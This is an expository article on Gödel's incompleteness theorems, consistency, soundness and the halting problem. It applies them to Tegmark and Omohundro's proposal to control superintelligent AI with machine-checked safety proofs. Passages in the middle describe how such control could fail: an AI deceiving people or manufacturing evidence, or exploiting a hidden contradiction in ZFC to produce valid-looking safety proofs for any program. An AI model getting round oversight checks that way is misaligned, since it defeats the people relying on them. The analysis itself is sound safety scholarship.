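# Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the limits of machine proof as a basis for trusting AI

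## Formal systems and what a proof checker checks

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are two results in mathematical logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Both are about formal systems, which are exactly specified languages and rules for writing proofs that a machine could check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statement in its own language, and no such system can prove its own consistency.

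The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that people could control and trust a machine far more intelligent than themselves by relying on proof. A simple program can check a proof, and no intelligence, however great, can prove a falsehood, such as that there are only finitely many primes. How much Gödel's theorems undermine this plan depends on what a proof checker checks and what is guaranteed when it accepts a proof.

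### Peano arithmetic, and a proof in five lines

A formal system (logicians also say "theory") has three parts: a language, a list of axioms that a machine can recognise, and rules of inference for deriving statements from other statements. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which deals with the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

PA's language is small. It has the symbol 0, the symbol S for "the next number after", the signs +, × and =, variables, brackets, and logical signs for "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→), "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃). The number 1 is S0, and 2 is SS0. More complex ideas have to be spelled out. For example, Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, expresses "z is prime" as (z > S0) ∧ ∀x∀y(¬(x × y = z) ∨ x = S0 ∨ y = S0).

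Six of the axioms fix the behaviour of S, + and ×, for every x and y:

1. Sx ≠ 0
2. if Sx = Sy, then x = y
3. x + 0 = x
4. x + Sy = S(x + y)
5. x × 0 = 0
6. x × Sy = (x × y) + x

These are already enough to prove that 1 + 1 = 2.

| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∀x∀y (x + Sy = S(x + y)) | axiom 4 |
| 2 | S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) | line 1, with S0 for x and 0 for y |
| 3 | ∀x (x + 0 = x) | axiom 3 |
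| 4 | S0 + 0 = S0 | line 3, with S0 for x |
| 5 | S0 + S0 = SS0 | line 2, replacing S0 + 0 by S0 as line 4 allows |

A proof checker is a program that goes down such a list and tests each line. It compares line 1 with the axioms, symbol by symbol, and finds it among them. For line 2, it takes line 1, drops the two "for every" signs, replaces x with S0 and y with 0, and checks that the result matches. It checks lines 3 and 4 the same way. For line 5, it takes line 2, replaces "S0 + 0" with "S0", and gets S0 + S0 = SS0, which matches. If line 5 had read S0 + S0 = SSS0, the comparison would have failed and the checker would have rejected the proof. The procedure doesn't depend on what "+" means, or on who wrote the proof, how clever they were or what they wanted.

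Six axioms do not go very far, though. Axiom 3 gives x + 0 = x, but to show that 0 + x = x for every x one needs induction: if 0 has a property, and if the next number after x has it whenever x does, then every number has it. A formal system has to pin down the word "property", and PA does so by allowing any property that a formula φ of its own language expresses. The induction axioms are therefore all the statements of the shape

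φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(Sx)) → ∀xφ(x),

one for each formula φ. That makes infinitely many axioms, and a checker cannot hold them in a list. It does not need to, since a program can easily test whether a given statement has this shape.

The usual system for mathematics beyond the natural numbers is ZFC, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms for sets plus the axiom of choice. Its language has a single basic relation, "is a member of", and mathematicians build everything else out of sets. For example, 0 is the empty set, and each later natural number is the set of all the natural numbers before it. Under these definitions, every theorem of PA becomes a theorem of ZFC. Chow remarks that most mathematicians, if pressed, would name ZFC as the system behind their proofs, though most could not state its axioms precisely.

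### Checking a proof and finding one

Checking a proof always ends, because a proof has finitely many lines, each line has finitely many symbols, and each line has only finitely many earlier lines from which it could follow. A long proof may take a long time to check, but a program can do all of the work, which is exactly what "mechanical" means in this subject. Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed a definition of a computable task in the 1930s, and the definitions turned out to be equivalent.

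Finding a proof is another matter. One method always works if anything does: write out every string of symbols, shortest first, and run the checker on each. If the statement has a proof, this program will come to it. If the statement has none, the program runs for ever, and a person waiting for the result cannot tell a missing proof from a long one. Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns against confusing the two tasks. There is a test for being a proof, while for systems of PA's strength there is usually no test for being a theorem, that is, a statement that has a proof. ("PA proves P" is the customary shorthand for "P has a proof from PA's axioms".)

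The plan to trust machines through proof relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. The machine can search for a proof, however much ingenuity that takes, and people need only run the checker.

### Consistent, sound and complete

How much a checked proof establishes depends on the formal system. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is *sound* if it proves only true statements, and *complete* if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation.

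"True" here means true of the natural numbers. For the definition of soundness, it is enough that a statement about numbers can be true although no one has proved it. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, may be an example, since nobody has proved or refuted it. In *An Introduction to Gödel's Theorems*, Smith describes the further thought that specifying how addition and multiplication work settles whether the conjecture is true, though he adds that this picture is too fanciful for comfort.

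A sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true. This is the only case in which one of these properties implies another, as small example systems show.

| System | Consistent | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q (PA without induction) | yes | yes | no |
| Q plus "0 + x ≠ x for some x" | yes | no | no |
| Arithmetic on a clock with two hours | yes | no | yes |
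| Presburger arithmetic (addition only) | yes | yes | yes |
| Any system with a contradiction | no | no | yes |

Q, or Robinson arithmetic, keeps the six axioms above, adds that every number except 0 is the successor of some number, and drops induction. All its axioms are true, so it is sound. It proves each individual case, 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + S0 = S0 and so on, but not the general statement that 0 + x = x for every x. We can show this by adding two objects, a and b, to the natural numbers. Each is its own successor, a + n = a and b + n = b for every ordinary number n, and x + a = b and x + b = a for every x, including a and b. The axioms for S and + still hold. (Axiom 4, for instance, requires x + Sa to equal S(x + a), and both are b.) Multiplication can be extended so that its axioms hold too. But 0 + a is b, so "0 + x = x for every x" is false in the enlarged collection. The rules of inference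 preserve truth in any collection, so no proof from Q's axioms can end with that statement. Q does not prove its negation either, since the negation is false of the ordinary numbers.

Adding the negation, "there is an x with 0 + x ≠ x", to Q as an axiom gives a system that is consistent, because the enlarged collection satisfies all its axioms, but unsound. The false axiom amounts to the statement that a certain program halts. The program tries 0, 1, 2 and so on, halting only if it finds an x for which 0 + x ≠ x, so it never halts. Consistency alone therefore does not guarantee that a program halts when the axioms imply that it does. In a comment under his post *Incompleteness ex machina* (2018), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks for this guarantee from any axioms for the whole of mathematics.

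On a two-hour clock, the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Axioms that describe this clock are consistent, and they are complete because one can settle any question in their language by trying both values for every variable. But they are false of the natural numbers, where 1 + 1 is not 0. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, has axioms that are true of the natural numbers, and Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that it is also complete. However, its language is too limited to define "prime".

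The last row of the table follows from a principle logicians call explosion. Suppose a system proves both P and not-P, and let R be any statement. From P, the system can prove "P or R". Not-P rules out P, so R follows. A system with one contradiction therefore proves every statement, which makes it complete but useless. Even a flawless checker for such a system would approve proofs of both "this reactor is safe" and "this reactor is not safe".

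### "Never" and "eventually" statements

Two kinds of statement matter most for questions about programs. The first is the "never" statement, which logicians call a Π1 statement. It has the form "every number passes this test", where the test is mechanical and always ends. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is one example. The test for an even number goes through the pairs of smaller numbers that add up to it and checks whether any pair consists of two primes. "This program never deletes the file" is another example, because it means that for every number n, the program has not deleted the file within its first n steps.

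An "eventually" statement, or Σ1 statement, has the form "some number passes this test". One example is "there is an odd perfect number", where a perfect number is one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Another is "this program halts", which means that for some n, the program has stopped after n steps. The negation of a "never" statement is an "eventually" statement, and vice versa.

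If an "eventually" statement is true, some number passes the test, and one can turn the record of that test into a formal proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even Q is strong enough for this. So every true "eventually" statement has a proof, and every false "never" statement has a refutation. A true "never" statement isn't guaranteed to have a proof, because no finite amount of testing covers all the numbers.

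It follows that if a consistent system containing Q proves a "never" statement, the statement is true. If it were false, some number would fail the test, and the system would prove that too, so it would be inconsistent. This is useful for anyone who wants to rely on proofs about software, because for "never" statements they can assume consistency instead of soundness. Consistency is not enough for "eventually" statements, as the example of the false axiom about 0 + x showed.

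Many statements have neither form as they stand. "There are infinitely many primes" means that for every number there is a larger prime, and the search for that prime has no obvious limit. Euclid's argument provides a limit by showing that for any prime p there is a larger prime no greater than p! + 1, where p! is the product of all the numbers from 1 to p. When the statement includes this limit, each case can be checked by a finite search, and the theorem becomes a "never" statement.

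### From programs to numbers

PA's language has no words for files or programs, so a statement about a program needs a translation. Take a program that holds one number, starting with 3. If the number is even the program halves it, if it is odd the program triples it and adds 1, and when it reaches 1 the program halts. The run is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. One can pack the whole run into a single number by using its entries as exponents of successive primes:

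2³ × 3¹⁰ × 5⁵ × 7¹⁶ × 11⁸ × 13⁴ × 17² × 19¹

Since every number factors into primes in only one way, the exponents can be recovered from the number. "This program halts" becomes "there is a number c in which the exponent of 2 is 3, each later exponent follows from the one before by the halving or tripling rule, and the last is 1". This is an "eventually" statement about divisibility. PA has no symbol for powers, but Gödel found a way to express them through addition and multiplication.

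A real program differs only in size. The contents of a computer's memory at any moment are a string of zeros and ones, which is a number in binary, and each step of the processor turns one number into another by a fixed rule. The claim "the program never deletes the file" becomes "no number codes a run of this program in which it deletes the file".

Formulas are also strings of symbols, and proofs are strings of formulas, so both have code numbers. "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" is therefore a relation between numbers. The proof checker can decide mechanically whether it holds, and a formula of PA can express it. PA's consistency can therefore be stated in PA's own language. The statement, written Con(PA), is that no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1 from PA's axioms. It is a "never" statement, like the one about the file.

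### What Hilbert asked for

In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert listed the consistency of arithmetic among the great open problems of mathematics. Two years later Bertrand Russell reported a contradiction in Gottlob Frege's logical system, which showed that reasonable-looking axioms can easily fail. By 1920 critics such as L. E. J. Brouwer were rejecting much of the established reasoning about infinite collections. Hilbert answered them in 1921 with a programme, described in Zach's *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, to write all of classical mathematics in formal systems and then prove those systems consistent using only "finitary" reasoning. Such reasoning uses elementary operations on signs that one can survey completely and doesn't appeal to infinite totalities.

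Sider's *Hilbert's program* gives a consistency proof of the kind Hilbert wanted for a much smaller system, the logic of "not" and "if … then". The proof assigns each sentence letter the value 1 (true) or 2 (false). "Not A" has the value 1 when A has 2, and 2 when A has 1. "If A then B" has the value 2 only when A has 1 and B has 2. A finite check shows that every axiom has the value 1 whatever values the letters take. Another shows that the single rule of inference, which derives B from A and "if A then B", gives a formula with the value 1 whenever both premises have the value 1. So every line of every proof has the value 1. The formula "not (if A then A)" always has the value 2, so it has no proof. By explosion, every formula has a proof in an inconsistent system, so this system is consistent.

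The same kind of argument works for PA. Its axioms are true of the natural numbers, its rules preserve truth, and no contradiction is true, so PA proves no contradiction. Chow points out that this argument is easy to carry out in ZFC and settles the matter by ordinary mathematical standards. Hilbert could not use it against his critics, because it assumes that the infinite set of all natural numbers exists and that every statement about them is either true or false. But Con(PA) concerns only finite strings of symbols, so it seemed reasonable to hope for a proof that mentioned nothing else.

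Hilbert also wanted completeness. In his 1900 address he declared that in mathematics "there is no ignorabimus" (no "we shall never know"), meaning that every mathematical question has an answer we can find. This would be literally true in a complete formal system, because a program could search for proofs of P and not-P side by side and would eventually find one of them.

In 1928 Hilbert assumed that PA was complete. Zach recounts that at the international congress in Bologna that year, Hilbert claimed that his collaborators Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann had proved the consistency of number theory. For the theory of the real numbers, he thought only one elementary theorem remained to be proved. All the finitary methods then in use seemed to fit inside the formal systems themselves, so a finitary proof of a system's consistency would also have been a proof within that system. It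 was still an open question whether a single formal system could prove every truth of arithmetic, and whether it could prove its own consistency.

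## The claim that no system can prove there are finitely many primes

Hilbert wanted a formal system that proves every truth. The plan to trust machines through proof needs the converse, that everything a system proves is true. Tegmark and Omohundro write in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that however intelligent a machine becomes, it "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible". Tegmark explains on the Future of Life Institute's page *Max Tegmark* why he would trust a superintelligence only on the basis of a proof: "no matter how smart it is, it can't do the impossible".

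The example of the primes comes from an interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Max Tegmark* (April 2023). According to Video Highlight's *Max Tegmark*, a written summary of the conversation, Tegmark doubted that even a superintelligent AI could prove that there are only finitely many primes.

### A proof from a machine nobody trusts

Tegmark and Omohundro want to protect devices such as DNA synthesisers, which assemble DNA to order. A synthesiser's software might be required never to produce any sequence on a list of dangerous ones. People write this requirement as a specification, a formal statement of what the software must do. AI may help them spot omissions, but they decide what the specification says. A powerful AI then writes the software and a proof that it meets the specification. Both may be far too long for anyone to read. A proof checker checks each line of the proof, and the synthesiser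 runs the software only if they all pass.

Tegmark and Omohundro let AI write the code and the proof but not the checker, so the checker is the program people have to understand, and it can be very short. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) says a checker for Metamath, a language for writing formal proofs, takes 350 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro's paper gives 300 lines and adds that this program can check any proof in ZFC in time proportional to the proof's length.

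Finding the proof is the hard part, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to make the search manageable by splitting a goal into smaller goals. For example, there are about a trillion strings of 40 zeros and ones (2⁴⁰), but a search that can find each half separately has to try only about two million (2²⁰ + 2²⁰).

The interview also took up an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, that a superintelligent machine could lie in its proof. According to Video Highlight, Tegmark answered that the checker is code, not a person. It only compares symbols, so eloquence can't affect the result (a bug in the checker might, but that is a separate problem). The paper argues that alternatives to proof are vulnerable because a clever adversary can manipulate people's beliefs about whether a system is safe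 and manufacture evidence for them to find. Tegmark therefore wants to reverse the way antivirus software works. Instead of blocking only programs recognised as harmful, a computer would run only those that come with a proof that they are trustworthy.

Tegmark and Omohundro name the parts of this scheme. *Proof-carrying code* is software delivered with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. The idea goes back to the computer scientist George Necula, whose 1998 thesis applied it to more modest properties, such as that a program never treats one type of data as another. *Provably compliant hardware* is hardware that provably meets a specification, such as a lock that opens only for the correct key, or a graphics processor (the kind of chip that runs most AI) that runs only proof-carrying code. A *provable contract* is secure hardware that checks whether an action complies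 with a formal rule before allowing it. It extends the "smart contracts" of blockchains, programs that carry out a transaction when certain conditions hold, to drones, robots and factories. *Provable meta-contracts* control how people create and change the other contracts, for instance by fixing a voting procedure.

One scenario used to illustrate the scheme involves terrorists who use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. The attackers would need a proof of safety at every stage. The design software would not produce a design without a proof that it was safe for humans, and the data centre's chips would not run an uncertified program. Without the required proofs, the synthesiser would not make the DNA and the drones would not take off.

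In most cases, the program that finally runs would be ordinary code rather than a neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the insides of language models too messy to verify easily, so they want to use networks to discover methods and then have AI rewrite them as code. Tegmark describes a small trial he ran with Ziming Liu. They trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automated procedure turned what it had learned into a Python program. They then used Dafny, a language for verified programs, to prove that the program adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data.

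Two years later, in a second talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported how often AI systems given only a specification produced code with a valid proof. They succeeded in 82% of attempts in Dafny, 44% in the programming language Rust and 27% in Lean, a proof assistant. These figures measure how often the method yields a usable program. A failed attempt wastes time but doesn't reduce safety, because the checker rejects it.

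### Euclid's proof inside Peano arithmetic

Euclid's proof, from around 300 BC, shows how to find a prime larger than any given number. Brilliant, a mathematics teaching site, notes that his argument was direct, although many textbooks present it as a proof by contradiction.

The argument relies on the lemma that every number greater than 1 has a prime divisor, which Stevens and Zeng (2016) state separately in *Proof that there are infinitely many primes*. A prime number is its own prime divisor. Any other number greater than 1 is the product of two smaller numbers greater than 1, so if those have prime divisors, it does too. The lemma follows by induction.

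Euclid's proof also needs a number m, other than 0, that is a multiple of every number from 1 to n. The number 1 works for n = 1. If m works for n, then m × (n + 1) works for n + 1, so by induction there is such an m for every n. By the lemma, m + 1 has a prime divisor q. If q were no larger than n, it would divide both m and m + 1, and therefore their difference, 1. No prime divides 1, so q is larger than n. For example, if n is 8, m can be 840. Then m + 1 is 841, which is 29 × 29, and 29 is a prime larger than 8.

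Each step uses only addition, multiplication and induction for properties that PA's language can express. So PA proves "for every n there is a prime greater than n". In the same language, "there are only finitely many primes" becomes "there is an n such that no prime is greater than n", which is the negation of that theorem. Any system that contains PA and proves there are finitely many primes is therefore inconsistent. ZFC contains PA in this sense, so if ZFC is consistent, it contains no such proof for a machine to find, however intelligent the machine is or however long it searches.

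The claim that there are finitely many primes is an unusually safe example because Peano arithmetic can refute it, so no consistent system that includes Peano arithmetic can prove it. When a system cannot refute a falsehood, a stronger system may prove that falsehood and still be consistent.

### Two systems that do prove the primes finite

In everyday English, nobody can prove a falsehood, because people stop calling an argument a proof once they learn that its conclusion is false. A proof checker tests only the steps, not whether the conclusion is true. If "proof" means an argument whose steps pass this check, then some systems do prove that there are finitely many primes.

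The claim is false because every inconsistent system proves, by explosion, that there are finitely many primes. PA with the extra axiom "there is a largest prime" is a crude example that nobody would adopt. But Frege adopted an inconsistent system without knowing it, and a checker for his system would have accepted a formal proof that there are finitely many primes. So would a checker for ZFC if ZFC contained a hidden contradiction. A machine's intelligence would then matter a great deal, because it might find a contradiction that people had missed, though it could not create one. The machine could then give any program a valid proof of safety. Nobody has found a contradiction in ZFC in about a century of use, which is good evidence that there is none, though it isn't a proof.

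A consistent system can also prove that there are finitely many primes, if it is too weak to carry out Euclid's argument. One such system starts with Q, the basic axioms for addition and multiplication, and adds a sign for "less than" with the usual rules of order. It allows induction only for formulas that do not contain "for every" or "there is". Such formulas can do little more than compare polynomials, as in "x² + 3 = 2xy or x < y". The last axiom is "some number exceeds every prime". The logician John Shepherdson's 1964 model shows that this system is consistent. A model is a collection of objects in which all the axioms are true, like the one used earlier for Q, which consisted of the natural numbers and two extra objects.

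The objects in Shepherdson's model are the natural numbers and expressions such as

½t² − 3√t + 7.

Here t stands for something infinitely large. An expression may contain finitely many positive powers of t, including fractional ones such as √t, plus a constant. The coefficients of the powers can be any real algebraic numbers, which are the real roots of polynomials with integer coefficients (½ and √2, for instance). The constant must be an integer, and the coefficient of the highest power must be positive. One expression is larger than another if subtracting the second from the first gives a positive leading term. So t is larger than every ordinary number, t − 5 is a little smaller than t, and √t is smaller than both but still infinite. The sum or product of two expressions is another expression of the same kind, and the basic axioms hold.

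The restricted induction axiom also holds. Suppose a formula φ without quantifiers is true of 0 but false of some expression. Since φ only compares polynomials, and a polynomial changes sign finitely many times, φ fails in finitely many stretches. A stretch may begin at a point outside the model, because the solution of an equation can include negative powers of t, such as 1/t. Dropping the negative powers and adjusting the constant to a whole number rounds that point to a neighbouring expression. So there is a least expression x for which φ fails. The induction axiom only applies to formulas that always carry over from one number to the next, and φ does not, because it is true of x − 1 and false of x.

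It remains to show that every infinite expression factors. Let x be one, with constant term k. If k is 0, then x = 2 × (x/2), and x/2 belongs to the model because its constant term is still 0. If k is not 0, choose a fractional power u of t small enough to turn x into a polynomial in u of degree at least 3. Every such polynomial with real algebraic coefficients is the product of two polynomials of lower degree, also with real algebraic coefficients. The constant terms of these factors multiply to k, but they might not be whole numbers. To correct this, divide one factor by its constant term and multiply the other by the same amount, so that the constants become 1 and k. (If both leading coefficients are now negative, change the sign of both factors.) Both factors then belong to the model, and both are infinite. For t + 1, one can take u to be the cube root of t:

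t + 1 = u³ + 1 = (u + 1)(u² − u + 1).

So no infinite expression is prime. The ordinary primes remain prime, since an ordinary number has only ordinary divisors, and t is larger than all of these primes. The axiom "some number exceeds every prime" is therefore true in the model, and a system whose axioms are all true in some model cannot prove a contradiction. Viewed from outside the model, infinitely many primes still lie below t. But in the language of arithmetic, "there are finitely many primes" means that some number exceeds every prime, and the system proves this in one line because it is an axiom.

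Euclid's argument fails at the lemma that every number greater than 1 has a prime divisor. No ordinary prime p divides t + 1, because the quotient would have the constant term 1/p, which isn't a whole number. Since the model has no other primes, t + 1 has no prime divisor. One can split t + 1 into factors, one of which has the form u + 1, then split u + 1 in the same way, and continue forever without reaching a prime. Proving the lemma requires induction for the property "has a prime divisor", which means "there is a prime that divides it", and the weak system does not allow induction for properties that contain "there is".

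Nobody would choose this system to certify software, and ZFC is far stronger. But Gödel's second theorem implies that some consistent extensions of PA prove other falsehoods, so a system's strength doesn't guarantee that what it proves is true.

### What consistency guarantees

Shepherdson's system has a false axiom about primes, but one could still rely on a proof in it that a program never deletes a file. The system is consistent and contains Q, and every "never" statement that such a system proves is true.

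Suppose the system proved that a program never deletes the file, when in fact the program deletes it at step 4,000,000. Anyone can run the program up to that step and record each state of its memory as a number. Each number can be calculated from the one before, and Q can prove the result of any such calculation with particular numbers. So the system would also prove that the program deletes the file at step 4,000,000, and it would be inconsistent. The same reasoning works for any other mechanical test.

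The argument doesn't assume that the system's other axioms are true. Even if ZFC were wrong about some remote infinite sets, a proof in ZFC that a program never deletes a file would be reliable as long as ZFC was consistent. This helps Tegmark and Omohundro's case, because their examples of what people might want from an advanced AI are that it never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons. All three are "never" statements if someone can define those acts in terms of what the program does, though connecting the definitions to the physical world is a separate problem.

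Consistency is not enough for "eventually" statements, as the false axiom about 0 + x showed, and Shepherdson's system helps to explain why. For each particular number, the system proves that there is a larger prime. For instance, it proves by a short calculation that 29 is a prime larger than 8. It also proves that some number exceeds every prime. These theorems do not contradict one another, because the system never proves that any particular number exceeds every prime. Ruling out 0, 1, 2 and so on takes infinitely many proofs, and no single proof can combine them.

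The same can happen with a claim such as "the cooling pump eventually starts". A consistent system might prove that the pump starts at some step while also proving, for each particular step, that the pump does not start then. The checker would accept the proof that the pump starts, even though it never does. Ruling this out requires assuming that every "eventually" statement the system proves is true. This property, called Σ1-soundness, is stronger than consistency.

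An engineer can often avoid the extra assumption by setting a deadline. "Whatever the temperature reading, the pump starts within 1,000 steps of the alarm" is a "never" statement, because one can test each reading by running the program for 1,000 steps. If the proof system is consistent, any such statement it proves is true. Deadlines also make specifications better, since "eventually" allows any finite delay.

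The statement that there are finitely many primes has neither form. It means that there is a number n above which no number is prime, and no finite calculation can confirm this for a given n. PA refutes this statement, but when a system does not refute a false statement of this kind, only the truth of the system's axioms guarantees that the system cannot prove it.

### Truths without proofs

Gödel's first theorem shows that there are truths a system cannot prove, which is compatible with the claim that everything the system proves is true. If a program is safe but its safety has no proof, the hardware does not run it. People lose a useful program, but nothing dangerous happens.

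Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that the absence of a safety proof implies danger. They use Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his incompleteness theorems and came earlier. Under this theorem, a statement that is true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. They add that even the largest computer has only finitely many states, and conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may well find.

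The completeness theorem alone does not support this conclusion. If a property has no proof, it fails in some model of the axioms, but that model may resemble Shepherdson's. In such a model, a program might delete the file only at step t, an infinite step that no real computer reaches.

Finiteness does support the conclusion, by a different route. A computer with fixed memory and no outside input must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. In principle, one can list every state it passes through, and if none is dangerous, the list is a proof of safety. (With outside input, one lists every state that any input could lead to.) But a gigabyte of memory is eight billion bits, which gives it 2 to the power of eight billion possible states, and nobody could write out or check a list anywhere near that long. So a safe machine may have no proof of safety short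 enough to use. If a person or a machine fails to find a proof, this shows only that nobody has yet ruled out a flaw, not that the system has one.

The claim that no intelligence can prove a falsehood is therefore true of any sound system, and for "never" statements it is true of any consistent system that contains Q. It is not true of formal systems in general, and the checker cannot determine whether it holds for the system in use. People have to judge whether the axioms are true before the first proof arrives, just as they decide what the specification should require. They have good reasons to accept PA, whose axioms describe familiar facts about counting, and most mathematicians accept ZFC too. A machine could produce a proof that the axioms are sound to replace this judgement, but that proof would also have to start from axioms.

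## Why no system proves every truth of arithmetic

If a system's axioms are true, it proves nothing false, but it may still fail to prove everything true. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that this failure is unavoidable once a system contains enough arithmetic. In the form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, the theorem applies to every formal system T that meets three conditions:

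1. A program can tell whether any given statement is an axiom of T.
2. T contains Q, the basic arithmetic without induction, or can translate Q into its own language, as ZFC can.
3. T is consistent.

For every such system T, there is a statement of arithmetic that T neither proves nor refutes. Either the statement or its negation is true, so T does not prove every truth of arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a program can construct such a statement from a description of T, and the constructed statement is a "never" statement.

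The theorem needs all three conditions. If we took every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom, the system would be consistent and complete and would contain Q, but no program could recognise its axioms. Presburger arithmetic is complete but does not contain Q, and an inconsistent system is complete because it proves every statement.

The theorem concerns one system at a time. It does not show that some truths are unprovable in every system, since any statement has a one-line proof in a system that takes it as an axiom.

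### Coding formulas as numbers

Gödel's proof constructs a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when the formal system T has no proof of G. The sentence refers to formulas and proofs through their code numbers.

We can code formulas with prime exponents, just as we coded a program's run. If the symbol 0 has the number 1, S has 2 and = has 3, the formula 0 = 0 becomes the list 1, 3, 1, and its code is 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270. Logicians write ⌜P⌝ for the code of a formula P, so ⌜0 = 0⌝ is 270.

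PA has no sign for powers, so Gödel used remainders to describe lists. For example, the numbers 43 and 2 store the list 1, 3, 1. The 2 gives the divisors 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 2×2 = 5 and 1 + 3×2 = 7, and dividing 43 by these leaves the remainders 1, 3 and 1. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that every list has a pair of numbers that stores it in this way. PA can express these remainders using only addition and multiplication, since "43 leaves the remainder 3 when divided by 5" means that 3 is less than 5 and that 43 = q × 5 + 3 for some q.

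With lists available, arithmetic can express "x is the code of a proof in T of the formula with code y". Call this formula Prf(x, y). The *provability predicate*, □P, is the formula "there is an x such that Prf(x, ⌜P⌝)". It has two properties that the proof relies on:

- If T proves P, then T proves □P. In this case □P is a true "eventually" statement, and Q proves all of those.
- If a particular number n is not the code of a proof of P, then T proves that it is not, because Q can carry out the check.

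If P has no proof, T can therefore rule out 0, 1, 2 and every other number individually. It doesn't follow that T proves ¬□P, which rules them all out at once.

### A sentence about its own code

The *diagonal lemma* shows how a sentence can refer to itself. For any formula A(x) with one free variable, it provides a sentence D such that T proves

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

So D is true exactly when its own code has the property A.

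The construction replaces the variable in a formula with the formula's own code. If "x is even" had the code 5,000, the result would be "5,000 is even". Let diag(n) be the code of the sentence we get by doing this to the formula with code n. A program can compute diag, so arithmetic can express it. Let B(x) be the formula "diag(x) has the property A", and let b be its code. The sentence D is B(b), which means "diag(b) has the property A". Putting b into B(x) gives D, so diag(b) is the code of D, and D means that its own code has the property A.

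An English sentence modelled on one by the philosopher W. V. Quine works in the same way: "has no proof when preceded by its own quotation" has no proof when preceded by its own quotation. It describes how to build a sentence, and following the description produces the same sentence, so it refers to itself without using the word "this".

Taking the property A to be "is not the code of a provable formula" gives Gödel's sentence G, and T then proves G ↔ ¬□G. The lemma shows that G and ¬□G have the same truth value, which is all the proof needs, but not that they have the same meaning. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the common description of G as a sentence that says "I have no proof" can mislead.

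### Why T proves neither G nor its negation

Suppose T proves G. Then T also proves □G, by the first property of the provability predicate. But T proves that G is equivalent to ¬□G, so it also proves ¬□G and is inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G. G is true exactly when T does not prove it, so in that case G is true.

Now suppose T proves ¬G. Then it proves □G, the statement that some number is the code of a proof of G. If T is consistent, no such proof exists, and by the second property T proves of each particular number that it is not the code of one. As in the cooling pump example, these results are peculiar together but not inconsistent.

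Gödel excluded this case with an extra assumption called ω-consistency. A system is ω-consistent if it never proves "some number has property A" while also proving, for each particular number, that it lacks A. Σ1-soundness, a weaker assumption, is also enough because it rules out a proof of □G, a false "eventually" statement. An extra assumption is necessary because some consistent systems refute their own G (the second incompleteness theorem supplies examples).

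Rosser removed the extra assumption by using a different sentence. His sentence R is equivalent to "for every proof of R, there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code".

Suppose T proves R, and let n be the code of the proof. If T is consistent, ¬R has no proof, so no number below n is the code of one. T can check these numbers one by one, so it proves that R has a proof for which no proof of ¬R has a smaller code. This statement is equivalent to ¬R, so T proves both R and ¬R, which contradicts the assumption that T is consistent.

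Suppose instead that T proves ¬R, with a proof whose code is m. If T is consistent, no number up to m is the code of a proof of R, and T can prove this too. T therefore proves that any proof of R has a larger code than the proof of ¬R coded by m. This is equivalent to R, so T proves both R and ¬R and is again inconsistent. Rosser's R requires only a finite check in each case, whereas Gödel's G required T to rule out infinitely many numbers at once.

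### The halting problem

A shorter proof of the theorem uses a result about programs. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a program C that takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. C loops forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. Now suppose we give C its own text. If C halts on it, H outputs yes, so C loops forever. If C doesn't halt, H outputs no, so C halts. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

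Suppose a sound system T, with axioms that a program can recognise, proved or refuted every statement of arithmetic. A program could then determine whether any program p halts on a given input by searching T's proofs until it found a proof that p halts or a proof that p doesn't. The answer would be right because T is sound. But Turing proved that no program can determine this for every program and input, so T is incomplete.

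This argument assumes that T is sound, but a small change reduces the assumption to consistency. Let E be a program that takes the text of a program p and searches T's proofs for either "p, given its own text, prints 1" or the negation of that statement. If E finds a proof that p prints 1, E prints 0 and stops. If it finds a proof of the negation, it prints 1 and stops. Now run E on its own text:

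- If T proved that E prints 1, E would find the proof and print 0. T can reproduce any finished calculation, so it would also prove that E prints 0 and not 1.
- If T proved that E does not print 1, E would find that proof and print 1, and T would prove this as well.

Either way, T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore proves neither statement, and E searches forever without printing anything. Aaronson's blog post introduced an essay by Sebastian Oberhoff that uses programs like this to prove both of Gödel's theorems and Rosser's.

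"E never prints 1" has the same form as the safety claims people might want to prove. If we replaced E's instruction to print 1 with one to delete a file, the new program would never delete the file, but T could not prove that.

### Adding the missing truth as an axiom

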